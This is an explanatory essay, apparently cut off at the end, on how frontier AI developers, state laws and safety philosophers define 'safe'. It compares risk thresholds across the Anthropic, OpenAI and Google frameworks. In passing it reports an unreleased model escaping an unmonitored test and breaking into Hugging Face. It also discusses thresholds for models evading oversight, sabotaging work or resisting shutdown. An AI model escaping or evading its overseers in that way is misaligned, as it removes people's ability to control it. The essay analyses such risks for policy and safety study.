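# What frontier AI developers mean by "safe": the standards in published safety frameworks, in law and in the philosophy of safety

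## Safety frameworks and four meanings of "safe"

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will check its models for the ability to cause severe harm, and what it will do if a model has it. These policies cover "frontier" models, the industry's word for the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

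Most safety frameworks work in much the same way. The developer identifies a few ways a model could contribute to a disaster, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or helping an attacker shut down a power grid. For each one, it sets a capability threshold, a description of the ability a model would need to be of real help, and tests new models for that ability. If a model has it, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring, and protecting its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run elsewhere. If the safeguards are not good enough, the developer delays the release or, under some frameworks, stops the training.

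Much then depends on what counts as "good enough". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the nonprofit METR, describes the purpose of these policies as keeping risk "at an acceptable level". OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but neither phrase specifies how much risk may remain.

### Where the frameworks came from, and which are in force

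METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic put the first such policy into effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind became the third frontier company with a framework in May 2024, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. That same month, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and developers, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

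The twelve policies differ in their commitments and in the risks they cover. All describe safeguards for released models, but by METR's count only nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Cohere's policy covers malware and unlawfully discriminatory outputs, while Anthropic's covers catastrophic risks. The policies began as voluntary promises, but California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

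Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the ninth version in under three years. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". Since the rewrite of February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. A further framework, on the pace of AI development, is due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

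Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April 2026, added a tier of "tracked" capability levels to the existing "critical" ones, among other changes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, assesses a new model against both.

Of the three companies, OpenAI has revised its framework least often. The second version came out in April 2025, and most of the document dates to December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In August 2026 OpenAI announced a rewrite, saying the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two events had prompted the rewrite: an upcoming model, Astra, seemed to have reached the framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability, and during testing an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models. The old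 framework was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

### Risk and its parts

The vocabulary is easier to follow with a household example. Take a steep staircase in a home with a toddler. The *harm* is a fall, which may mean anything from a bruise to a fractured skull. The *probability* is the chance of such a fall over some period, say a year. *Risk* combines the two, and the usual way to combine them is to multiply:

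expected harm = probability × severity

Suppose a child has a 1-in-50 chance of a serious fall in a year if the stairs are open, and a 1-in-1,000 chance once the parents fit a gate. The 1-in-50 risk is the *inherent risk*. The gate is a safeguard, and the 1-in-1,000 risk that remains is the *residual risk*, because somebody might forget the latch or the child might learn to climb.

Multiplying a harm's probability by its severity loses some information. If a death counts as a thousand times worse than a bruise, then a 1-in-10 chance of a bruise and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a death have the same expected harm, but many parents would refuse to treat them alike. Policies about catastrophe concern rare and terrible harms, where expected harm reflects least of what people care about.

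Developers use both concepts of risk, often without naming them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* excerpts a 2025 text in which Google DeepMind defined its critical levels as those at which a model may pose heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", which is inherent risk. Anthropic promises to analyse "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations", which is residual risk. A model can therefore have alarming inherent risk and still be releasable if safeguards make its residual risk acceptable. OpenAI treated Astra this way when it paired the finding that the model had reached the Critical level with stronger safeguards for its release. When a company calls a released model safe, it normally means that the residual risk is acceptable, so the claim depends on how well the safeguards work.

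### Four things "safe" can mean

Parents who say that their stairs are safe could have any of four claims in mind.

They could mean that no harm occurs, as when the child grows up without a fall. This is the plainest sense of the word, but it is nearly useless to anyone who has to decide in advance, because it can only be checked afterwards. By this standard, a child who spends a year beside open stairs and happens not to fall was safe. Luck is an even bigger problem with catastrophes. A disaster that is unlikely in any given year will usually not happen even to a reckless developer, so a clean record is weak evidence of care. The developers do not promise safety in this sense. Anthropic expects its protections against chemical and biological misuse to meet the standard it recommends to the industry, but adds that it "cannot make guarantees" when attackers keep adapting.

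Or they could mean that the probability of harm is below some limit. This can be judged beforehand, at least in principle, and it allows staircases to be compared. It needs two numbers, an estimate and a limit, but the AI frameworks tend to use words instead. For example, Anthropic recommends that developers show that small groups of users will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm", but gives no figure for the probability.

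A third possibility is that there is a margin against error, so that the gate would hold a child twice as heavy as theirs. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) explains that engineers routinely work this way. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can by calculation bear twice the greatest load it will meet in practice, and engineers can build in that reserve without knowing the probability of an overload. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a similar margin, a sixfold buffer between current models and the point of concern. The company dropped it in October 2024 because the science of testing models was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Google's tracked levels can serve a related purpose because, as *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes them, they lie below its red lines.

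Finally, the parents might mean that they have good reason to believe the stairs will not hurt anyone, because they followed the instructions, shook the gate hard and read the test report. If their neighbours have an identical gate that nobody has checked, the chance of a fall could be the same in both houses, but only the first family is entitled to say that its stairs are safe. Anthropic's current policy relies heavily on this sense, because the standard in its recommendations is a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow.

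The last sense requires good reason to believe a claim about safety, but it doesn't specify the claim, so it cannot stand alone as a standard. The claim has to come from one of the other three senses: that no harm will occur, that the probability of harm is low enough, or that the margin is wide enough. However careful the arguments are, showing that the probability is below one in a million is different from showing that it is below one in a hundred.

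### "Judged acceptable"

The best-known definition of safety in the literature on risk comes from *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), in which the American scientist William Lowrance wrote that a thing is safe "if its risks are judged to be acceptable". He separated measuring risk from judging safety, which people often confuse. Measuring risk is the scientific job of estimating how likely and how bad the harm is. Judging safety is a matter of values, since no measurement can settle how much risk people ought to accept. A toxicologist can estimate how many extra cancers a solvent will cause among factory workers, but cannot determine from toxicology alone whether that number is acceptable.

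International standards follow the same pattern. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for people who draft safety standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Under the guide, whether a risk is tolerable depends on what people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. The guide also advises drafters to avoid "safe" as an adjective where it adds no information, because readers are likely to take it as a guarantee that there is no risk. Following this advice, drafters would write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

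METR's "acceptable level" and Anthropic's older "acceptable levels" are standards of this kind. The definition has the merit of making the value judgement explicit, but it leaves two gaps that matter for the AI frameworks.

Lowrance's definition requires that risks be "judged" acceptable but does not specify who judges them. Guide 51 at least refers to society. If the company's own judgement is enough, a company can make its model safe just by accepting more risk, which cannot be right.

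The other concerns benefits. People accept large risks when the gain is large. A patient with weeks to live may reasonably take an experimental drug that kills one user in ten, and her doctor may agree that the risk is acceptable, but neither of them would call the drug safe. A larger benefit can make a risk more acceptable without making it any smaller. This matters in practice because Anthropic now undertakes to explain in its regular risk reports whether benefits justify the risks it has identified. Concluding that they do would mean that the company finds the risk worth taking, but it would not establish that the model is safe in any of the four senses.

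### More than the opposite of risk

In "Safety is more than the antonym of risk" (2006), the philosophers of technology Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson tried to define safety more rigorously. They criticized the habit of treating a thing as safe exactly to the degree that its risk is low.

They begin by separating absolute from relative safety. Something is absolutely safe against a harm when no risk of that harm remains. It is relatively safe when the risk is low enough by some standard, or lower than that of an alternative. The US Supreme Court took the relative view in a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, holding that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". AI developers take it too. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", but that the right choices can make them very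 small. A listener who takes "safe" to mean absolutely safe will think a speaker who means relatively safe has promised more than they have.

Safety can also be subjective or objective. Stairs are subjectively safe if somebody believes they are safe, and objectively safe if they are safe regardless of what anyone believes. In the Hugging Face break-in, the people in charge thought the test was safe enough to run without monitoring, but the model escaped. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

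The paper then considers four possible dimensions of safety: the severity of the harm, its probability, epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge) and control. Severity and probability are uncontroversial. The paper departs from the simple view on epistemic uncertainty, and a small calculation shows why this might be a separate dimension.

Suppose there are two models of stair gate. Long experience with the first shows that 1 in 1,000 fails in a year. The second is new. Its designers are 90 per cent sure that it never fails, but they see a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that would make 1 in 100 fail in a year. The new gate's overall probability of failure is therefore 0.1 × 0.01, which is also 1 in 1,000. Judged only by probability and severity, the gates are equally safe. If a thousand of each are sold, about one of the old gates can be expected to fail each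 year. Probably none of the new gates will fail, but there is a 10 per cent chance that around ten will, all from the same cause. On Möller, Hansson and Peterson's account, the old gate is safer, other things being equal, because people understand it better.

A strict Bayesian, who holds that a rational person should fold all their doubts into one probability, would say that the two are equivalent for a single family buying a single gate, and that any further unease is just a dislike of ambiguity. That is hard to refute for one purchase, but the argument is weaker when the same product goes to thousands of homes, because a hidden flaw then affects all of them at once. A released AI model is this kind of product, since its many copies share the same flaws.

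Hansson gives a different reason not to rely on the estimate alone. He borrows decision theory's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are unknown or known too imprecisely. Roulette is an example of risk, but he thinks nearly all real decisions are more like choosing between two dinner parties, which is an example of uncertainty. For instance, drivers with better brakes have sometimes driven faster, and it is hard to assign a meaningful probability to that kind of reaction before a new design is on the road.

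His central example starts with the Titanic, whose builders divided the hull into sixteen compartments, four of which could flood without danger. People believed the ship was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for about half of those on board. Hansson then asks the reader to imagine a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for a truly unsinkable ship. According to the analysis, sinking is so unlikely that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved, money that could save far more people elsewhere. He argues that a good engineer should still fit the lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong and an error could be disastrous.

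This argument is persuasive up to a point. As Hansson notes, it is difficult to see how a calculation could account for the possibility that it is itself mistaken. But the same reasoning would justify a second set of lifeboats, and then a third, since the calculation behind each set might also be wrong. The argument shows that a low risk estimate is not enough reason to stop adding safeguards, but it gives no rule for when to stop.

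Möller, Hansson and Peterson leave out control, the last of the four candidates. People tend to feel safer at the wheel than in the passenger seat, but that is subjective safety. An airline passenger, who controls nothing, is in less danger per mile than the driver of a car. Where control helps, it makes harm less likely or less severe, so listing it separately would count the same benefit twice. Leaving it out is compatible with treating "loss of control" over an AI system as a risk, as several developers do, including xAI and Naver. Losing control of a powerful system can lead to harm, and many people would call it a harm in its own right, so the account already covers it without a fourth dimension.

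The paper concludes from these three dimensions that objective safety is, strictly speaking, unattainable. The severity of a harm depends on values, and no measurement can settle whether losing a leg is worse than losing a home. Decision-makers have only estimates of probabilities, and uncertainty depends on what people know. A subjective concept would be no better, since anyone who felt sure they were safe would count as safe, however unfounded their confidence. The paper settles on an *intersubjective* concept, based on judgements that informed people can share and check against each other, which it regards as the nearest available thing to objectivity.

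This partly fills the gap Lowrance left about who should judge safety. A judgement that a product is safe carries more weight the better it would hold up when examined by competent people who did not make the product. By that test, the frameworks are at an early stage. The commentary on *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. Anthropic concedes in its own policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and says the best remedy is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

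### Aven's reply

The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven answered in 2009 with "Safety is the antonym of risk for some perspectives of risk". He agrees that safety cannot be the opposite of risk if risk is only probability combined with severity, but he considers this a poor definition of risk. He prefers to define risk by the possible events, their consequences, and the uncertainty about both. Probability is then one tool for describing uncertainty, and an imperfect one, because a probability can be based on decades of records or on a guess. Under this definition, the untested gate carries more risk than the familiar one even though their average failure rates are the same, and less risk again means more safety.

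This dispute is largely about words. Both sides think something can be unsafe despite a low estimate if little knowledge supports that estimate. They disagree about whether "risk" includes this lack of knowledge. The choice matters more in a safety framework than in an academic discussion because it determines what the developer has promised. A developer that promises acceptable risk in the narrow sense keeps that promise once its best estimate is low enough. If it means risk as Aven does, it must also show that the estimate deserves trust.

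Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates the difference. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reported in February that the model did not cross the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult", and that the assessments involved were more subjective than the company would like. Under the narrow definition, the model was below the threshold and the growing doubt concerned only the method of assessment, whereas Aven's definition counts that doubt as part of the risk. Anthropic acted more in line with Aven's definition, since it did not rely on the determination alone but also published a separate report on the danger that the model might sabotage the company's work.

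## Which harms count, and how large they must be

Whether a model counts as safe depends on which harms its developer considers. Most safety frameworks and laws set a severity threshold, and their rules apply only to harms above it. The highest numerical threshold is at least forty times the lowest.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the highest threshold. It covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework and may change this definition.

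California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets a much lower threshold. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user, according to the copy of the act in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An earlier draft set the number of casualties at more than 100, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

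New York replaced its own definition with California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. Illinois then adopted a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical" to the other two. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

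The EU's AI Act sets no numerical threshold for the size of a harm. Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread at scale. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Anthropic and Google also give no figures for how large a harm must be. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in "its plain meaning", for the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause. It declines to adopt any statutory definition and deals with SB 53 in separate documents. It does offer one yardstick in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, a pandemic with more than seven million recorded deaths. Google attaches "significant" harm to its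 tracked capability levels and "severe" harm to its critical ones.

OpenAI has a second threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a separate document published in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU. The risks it covers include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident. California's figure of 50 covers serious injuries as well as deaths, so OpenAI's paraphrase is narrower than the statute, although the framework's word "including" leaves room for other harms.

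| Text | Term | Harm to people | Financial harm | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "severe harm" | "death or grave injury of thousands of people" | "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" | None in the definition, but five further criteria decide which capabilities OpenAI tracks |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "systemic risk" | "greater than 50 fatalities" | "$1 billion of property damages or losses" | Single incident |
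| California, SB 53 | "catastrophic risk" | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | More than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property" | Single incident; three listed kinds of conduct |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | "catastrophic risk" | Same as California | Same as California, without losses in share value | Same as California |
| EU AI Act | "systemic risk" | No number; "negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights" | No number; "significant impact on the Union market" | Specific to the most capable models; able to spread at scale |
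| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | "catastrophic risk" | No number; "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | No number | None |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | "significant" and "severe" | No number | No number | Four risk domains |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least 200 billion, OpenAI's main threshold is about 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times for financial damage. Dividing each financial threshold by the matching casualty threshold gives $20 million per casualty for California and about $100 million for OpenAI. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at a little over $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The drafters may not have meant the two thresholds in each definition to be equivalent, but both texts count a financial loss only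 if it is unusually large.

### An attack that kills sixty people

Suppose a few people with no scientific training get expert-level help from a model, make a chemical weapon and release it in a railway station, killing 60. In California this counts as a catastrophe, and the developer would have to report it. It will also count as one in New York and Illinois once their laws take effect. The attack falls far below the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework but above the one in its Frontier Governance Framework. It probably isn't catastrophic in Anthropic's sense, because it would be hard to argue that it destabilizes global systems. Google sets no numerical threshold, so it could classify the harm as significant or severe. An EU regulator could point to the effect on public safety, but would still have to argue that such harm can spread at scale.

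The gap between these thresholds is smaller in practice. Developers use severity thresholds mainly to choose which risks to prepare for, and a model that can help a novice kill 60 people with a chemical weapon can probably help one kill thousands. OpenAI would require safeguards for this model anyway, because its capability threshold for such weapons concerns helping novices make known agents, whatever the number of victims. The gap matters more for harms that can only reach a limited scale. If a model could help people derail trains but do nothing worse, its developer could reasonably leave that ability out of a framework about thousands of deaths.

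California's other conditions exclude some harms however large they are. The same 60 people could die in a hospital because doctors followed a model's mistaken advice about a dose. The risk of such an accident is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even if 6,000 people die, because the model gave no help with a weapon, the doctors were supervising it, and it didn't escape anyone's control. The law also leaves out information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, so even the station attack might not count if the model had only repeated a published recipe.

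### Harm that is large only in total

Suppose a popular chatbot gives slightly wrong advice about a common painkiller. Over a year, 100,000 users each fall ill for a few days, and nobody dies.

OpenAI's definition excludes these illnesses because they are not grave and their cost is far below hundreds of billions of dollars. The three state laws would exclude them for any one of three reasons: the injuries aren't serious, there are many incidents instead of one, and bad medical advice isn't among the conduct they list. Anthropic leaves harms outside its safety framework to its Usage Policy, which governs what customers may do with its models, and to its research on societal impacts. Google has capability levels only for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and AI research and misalignment, so this case would fall under its general practices on responsible AI.

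The EU's definition is the most likely to cover the case, since it refers to both a model's reach and public health. But the risk must also be specific to the most capable models, and an older chatbot could give the same bad advice.

Moral philosophers have long disputed whether small harms should be added together. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), imagines a technician named Jones who is trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Freeing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should free him however many people are watching, because no number of small disappointments outweighs one person's agony. A utilitarian would reply that with enough viewers, their total disappointment would outweigh his pain. Scanlon's view gives some support to a framework that ignores trivial harms,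 but much less to one that ignores serious harms because they are scattered.

In a worse version of the painkiller case, 5,000 users suffer permanent kidney damage, one at a time, in different cities. This would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which covers grave injury to thousands of people and doesn't require a single incident. It would fall outside California's definition, which does. OpenAI's threshold is usually forty times higher than California's, but in this case it is the more inclusive of the two.

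It is hard to think of a moral reason why 5,000 scattered injuries should matter less than 51 in one place. The practical reason is that a developer can see the first hundred scattered cases and correct the model, whereas a disaster may be over before anyone can react. But this depends on somebody noticing, and a few thousand extra cases of kidney damage are easy to miss among the millions that occur anyway.

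### OpenAI's five criteria

Even a harm that is large enough may not get into the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI gives its closest attention to what it calls Tracked Categories, areas of capability that it measures for each covered release and for which it prepares safeguards in advance. To qualify, a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
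- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost, or the particular attackers in question could not.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

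Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Five others are Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but doesn't treat as fully developed risks. They include help with nuclear and radiological weapons, and a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown.

The requirement that a risk be measurable is odd because it depends on the state of testing, which has little to do with how dangerous the capability is. A risk may fail the requirement because nobody understands it well. Möller, Hansson and Peterson defend an account of safety in which that sort of ignorance makes a system less safe. OpenAI answers that it needs time to develop tests and can promote a Research Category later. This is a reasonable way to organise research, but in the meantime some of the least understood risks have no capability threshold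 of their own.

Critics might also object that the last criterion excludes some harms, though only those that are both slow and reversible. It includes a long blackout, which is reversible but which people feel at once, and a slow change that nobody can undo. The exclusion is still a problem, because a harm that could be remedied can go unremedied for a very long time.

Leaded petrol is an example from outside AI. Companies began selling it in 1923, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The damage built up slowly, and selling petrol without lead was a feasible remedy throughout. The UN Environment Programme estimates that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. A rule with OpenAI's final criterion could easily have excluded this harm, and California's single-incident requirement certainly would have. An AI counterpart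 might be a gradual loss of the public's ability to tell true from false, which people could in principle reverse but might not notice until late.

One of Anthropic's thresholds treats delay differently. It covers AI systems capable of sabotage that would make a global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially" more likely, even if the catastrophe might be years away. This includes some slow harms, but only those that end in a global disaster and can't be undone.

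Developers reply to such objections that other policies cover what the frameworks leave out. OpenAI notes that its wider safety measures address many harms below the severe level, and Anthropic wants to keep its policy focused on the risks it considers most important. This is sensible, because a document that tried to cover everything from insults to pandemics would probably address the most severe harms poorly.

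A harm that moves from a safety framework to another policy loses its check before release. When OpenAI removed persuasion and manipulation from its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would rely on its terms of service, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring for violations after release. These measures may work well, but they mostly apply once people are using the model, whereas a capability threshold can delay the release itself.

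Legal requirements have since led OpenAI to address manipulation again. It is one of the four systemic risks in the company's Frontier Governance Framework, although OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and still thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Google's main safety policy includes a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI's main policy leaves manipulation out. The two companies have similar products, so this difference suggests that the choice depends on more than the size of the danger.

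### Zero harm as a goal

None of these frameworks promises absence of harm, and the state laws don't require it either.

Sweden, however, has adopted something close to it in road safety. In 1997 its parliament approved Vision Zero, the long-term goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. The policy also has a severity threshold, since it tolerates dented bumpers and minor injuries. It assumes that people will make mistakes and gives the designers of the road system the main responsibility for ensuring that those mistakes don't kill. Sweden has put barriers between opposing lanes on rural roads, replaced junctions with roundabouts and lowered speed limits where cars and pedestrians mix.

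Critics say zero road deaths can't be achieved, so pursuing it is irrational. In "Can injury prevention efforts go too far?" (1999), the Norwegian economist Rune Elvik noted that each further life saved on the roads tends to cost more than the last. Getting close to zero, he argued, could therefore raise total deaths by taking money from other things that keep people alive.

Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson answered the charge of irrationality in "Vision Zero – Is it irrational?" (2007). They argue that a goal can be worth having even if nobody will fully reach it, provided that people can get closer to it, can tell how close they are, and are motivated by it to act. A target of zero can also be defended on moral grounds, because any higher target seems to declare some number of deaths satisfactory, and a minister would find it hard to explain to a bereaved family that their loss was within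 the target.

Road deaths in Sweden fell from 541 in 1997 to a little over 200 a year in the early 2020s. This is encouraging but doesn't settle the argument, because deaths also fell in many countries without such a goal, and Sweden missed its first interim target of halving deaths by 2007. Defending zero as a goal also doesn't answer Elvik's objection, which is about cost. A government can keep the goal and still limit its spending on it, which is roughly what Sweden has done.

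The defence works for a goal, but it wouldn't work for a condition of release. Sweden kept its roads open even though they were not yet harmless. An AI developer has to decide whether to release a model as it stands, and if the condition were zero risk, it could never release one. A developer could still adopt Vision Zero's attitude to the harm that remains, treating every serious injury involving its model as a design fault, even when the total was well within what it had judged acceptable.

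### Counting what goes right

The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel objects to defining safety by harm. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), he uses "Safety-I" for the usual view that a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. He proposes adding "Safety-II", the view that a system is safe when as many things as possible go right. If an operation fails once in 10,000 attempts, investigators usually study the one failure and ignore the 9,999 successes. Hollnagel thinks this is a mistake because success takes work. Hospital patients, for instance, are often safe because a nurse noticed an odd prescription and telephoned the doctor, and investigators who look only at accidents won't learn about that call.

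The American engineer Nancy Leveson replied in *Safety III* (2020) that Hollnagel's picture of traditional safety work is a caricature. Engineers analyse hazards in advance and design systems to avoid them, rather than only investigating accidents after they happen.

Safety-II has a more basic problem as a standard for frontier models. Counting successes reveals little about rare catastrophes, because a model could answer a billion questions well and then help someone start a pandemic. That user would consider the last answer a success too, so applying Safety-II still requires a definition of harm.

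It is useful because it draws attention to how people notice trouble and recover from it. The Hugging Face break-in fell far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, but it exposed a weakness in detection, because nobody was monitoring the model when it escaped. Constantin reports that OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it increases the computing required by about 20 per cent.

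## Capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk

A developer that has chosen which harms count must still judge whether a model could cause them. Nobody can measure the frequency of catastrophes that have never happened, so developers usually measure what a model can do. If the model lacks a dangerous capability, they treat its risk as acceptable. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that "our models' own limitations" had so far given it confidence, in the areas it tracked, that the models were safe to release.

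Safety frameworks have used capability thresholds from the start. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy institute GovAI, Anthropic tied its safeguards to capability levels in its first policy and promised a pause if the safeguards weren't ready before the next level.

### How Google decides

Google has identified four areas in which its models could cause serious harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI research together with misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Google traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and works out the minimum capability a model would need for each path to work. It sets a critical capability level at that minimum and tracked levels below it.

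Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google runs "early warning evaluations", which test the model on tasks drawn from the scenarios Google has worked out. Testers give the model tools, extra computing time and other aids that real users might supply, then judge how close it comes to each level. A later version gets the full assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the case for accepting the risk. Google can also skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers, provided it would find the residual risk acceptable even if the model had reached one of the levels.

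If the model has reached a capability level, Google adds safeguards and assesses the residual risk. If it hasn't reached any, Google deems the risk acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the scenarios. Google DeepMind (2025) still applies safeguards to such a model as a normal part of development, but its judgment that the risk is acceptable doesn't depend on them.

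The table gives the levels in version 3.1. The last column shows how well Google thinks the industry should protect the weights, on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Google added the "2+" step, which means extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

| Area | Level | What puts a model at this level | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Tracked | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | No set level |
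| CBRN | Critical | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Critical | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Manipulation | Critical (exploratory) | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high, adding expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | Understands its surroundings and evades basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" a significant loss of human control | No set level |
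| AI research: acceleration | Critical | "Has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress well above historical rates | 3 |
| AI research: automation | Critical | Can do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at similar cost | 4 |

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets two capability levels in each of its three tracked areas. A model is at the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and at the Critical level if it creates a new kind of threat.

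| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to attacking on a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
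| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a good mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, or delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI requires stronger security for a model rated High in any of the three areas. If the rating is for biology and chemistry or for cybersecurity, it also requires protection against misuse before releasing the model outside the company. For a High rating in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires protection against a misaligned model before large-scale use within the company, because a model skilled at hacking might get past the monitoring that guards against every other risk. If a model is rated Critical in any area, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

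To decide on a rating, OpenAI first runs automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level. If the scores stay below their thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, can conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for evidence that takes longer and costs more to gather, such as laboratory studies with volunteers.

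Other developers published variants of this scheme in 2025. Amazon set one critical threshold each for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Microsoft graded models from low to critical risk, and required further review and safeguards before releasing any that it rated high or critical. Meta defined its thresholds by outcomes. It would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" somebody to carry out a catastrophic scenario, and would withhold one that gave significant help but wasn't enough by itself. xAI set a limit on behaviour, requiring the finished system to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. A very capable model with good safeguards could therefore meet xAI's condition and still exceed Amazon's thresholds, which don't depend on how the model behaves.

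### The inference from incapability to safety

The reasoning behind a capability threshold fits into three lines:

1. A model can contribute to severe harm only if it has capability C.
2. This model lacks C.
3. Therefore this model cannot contribute to severe harm, and its risk is acceptable.

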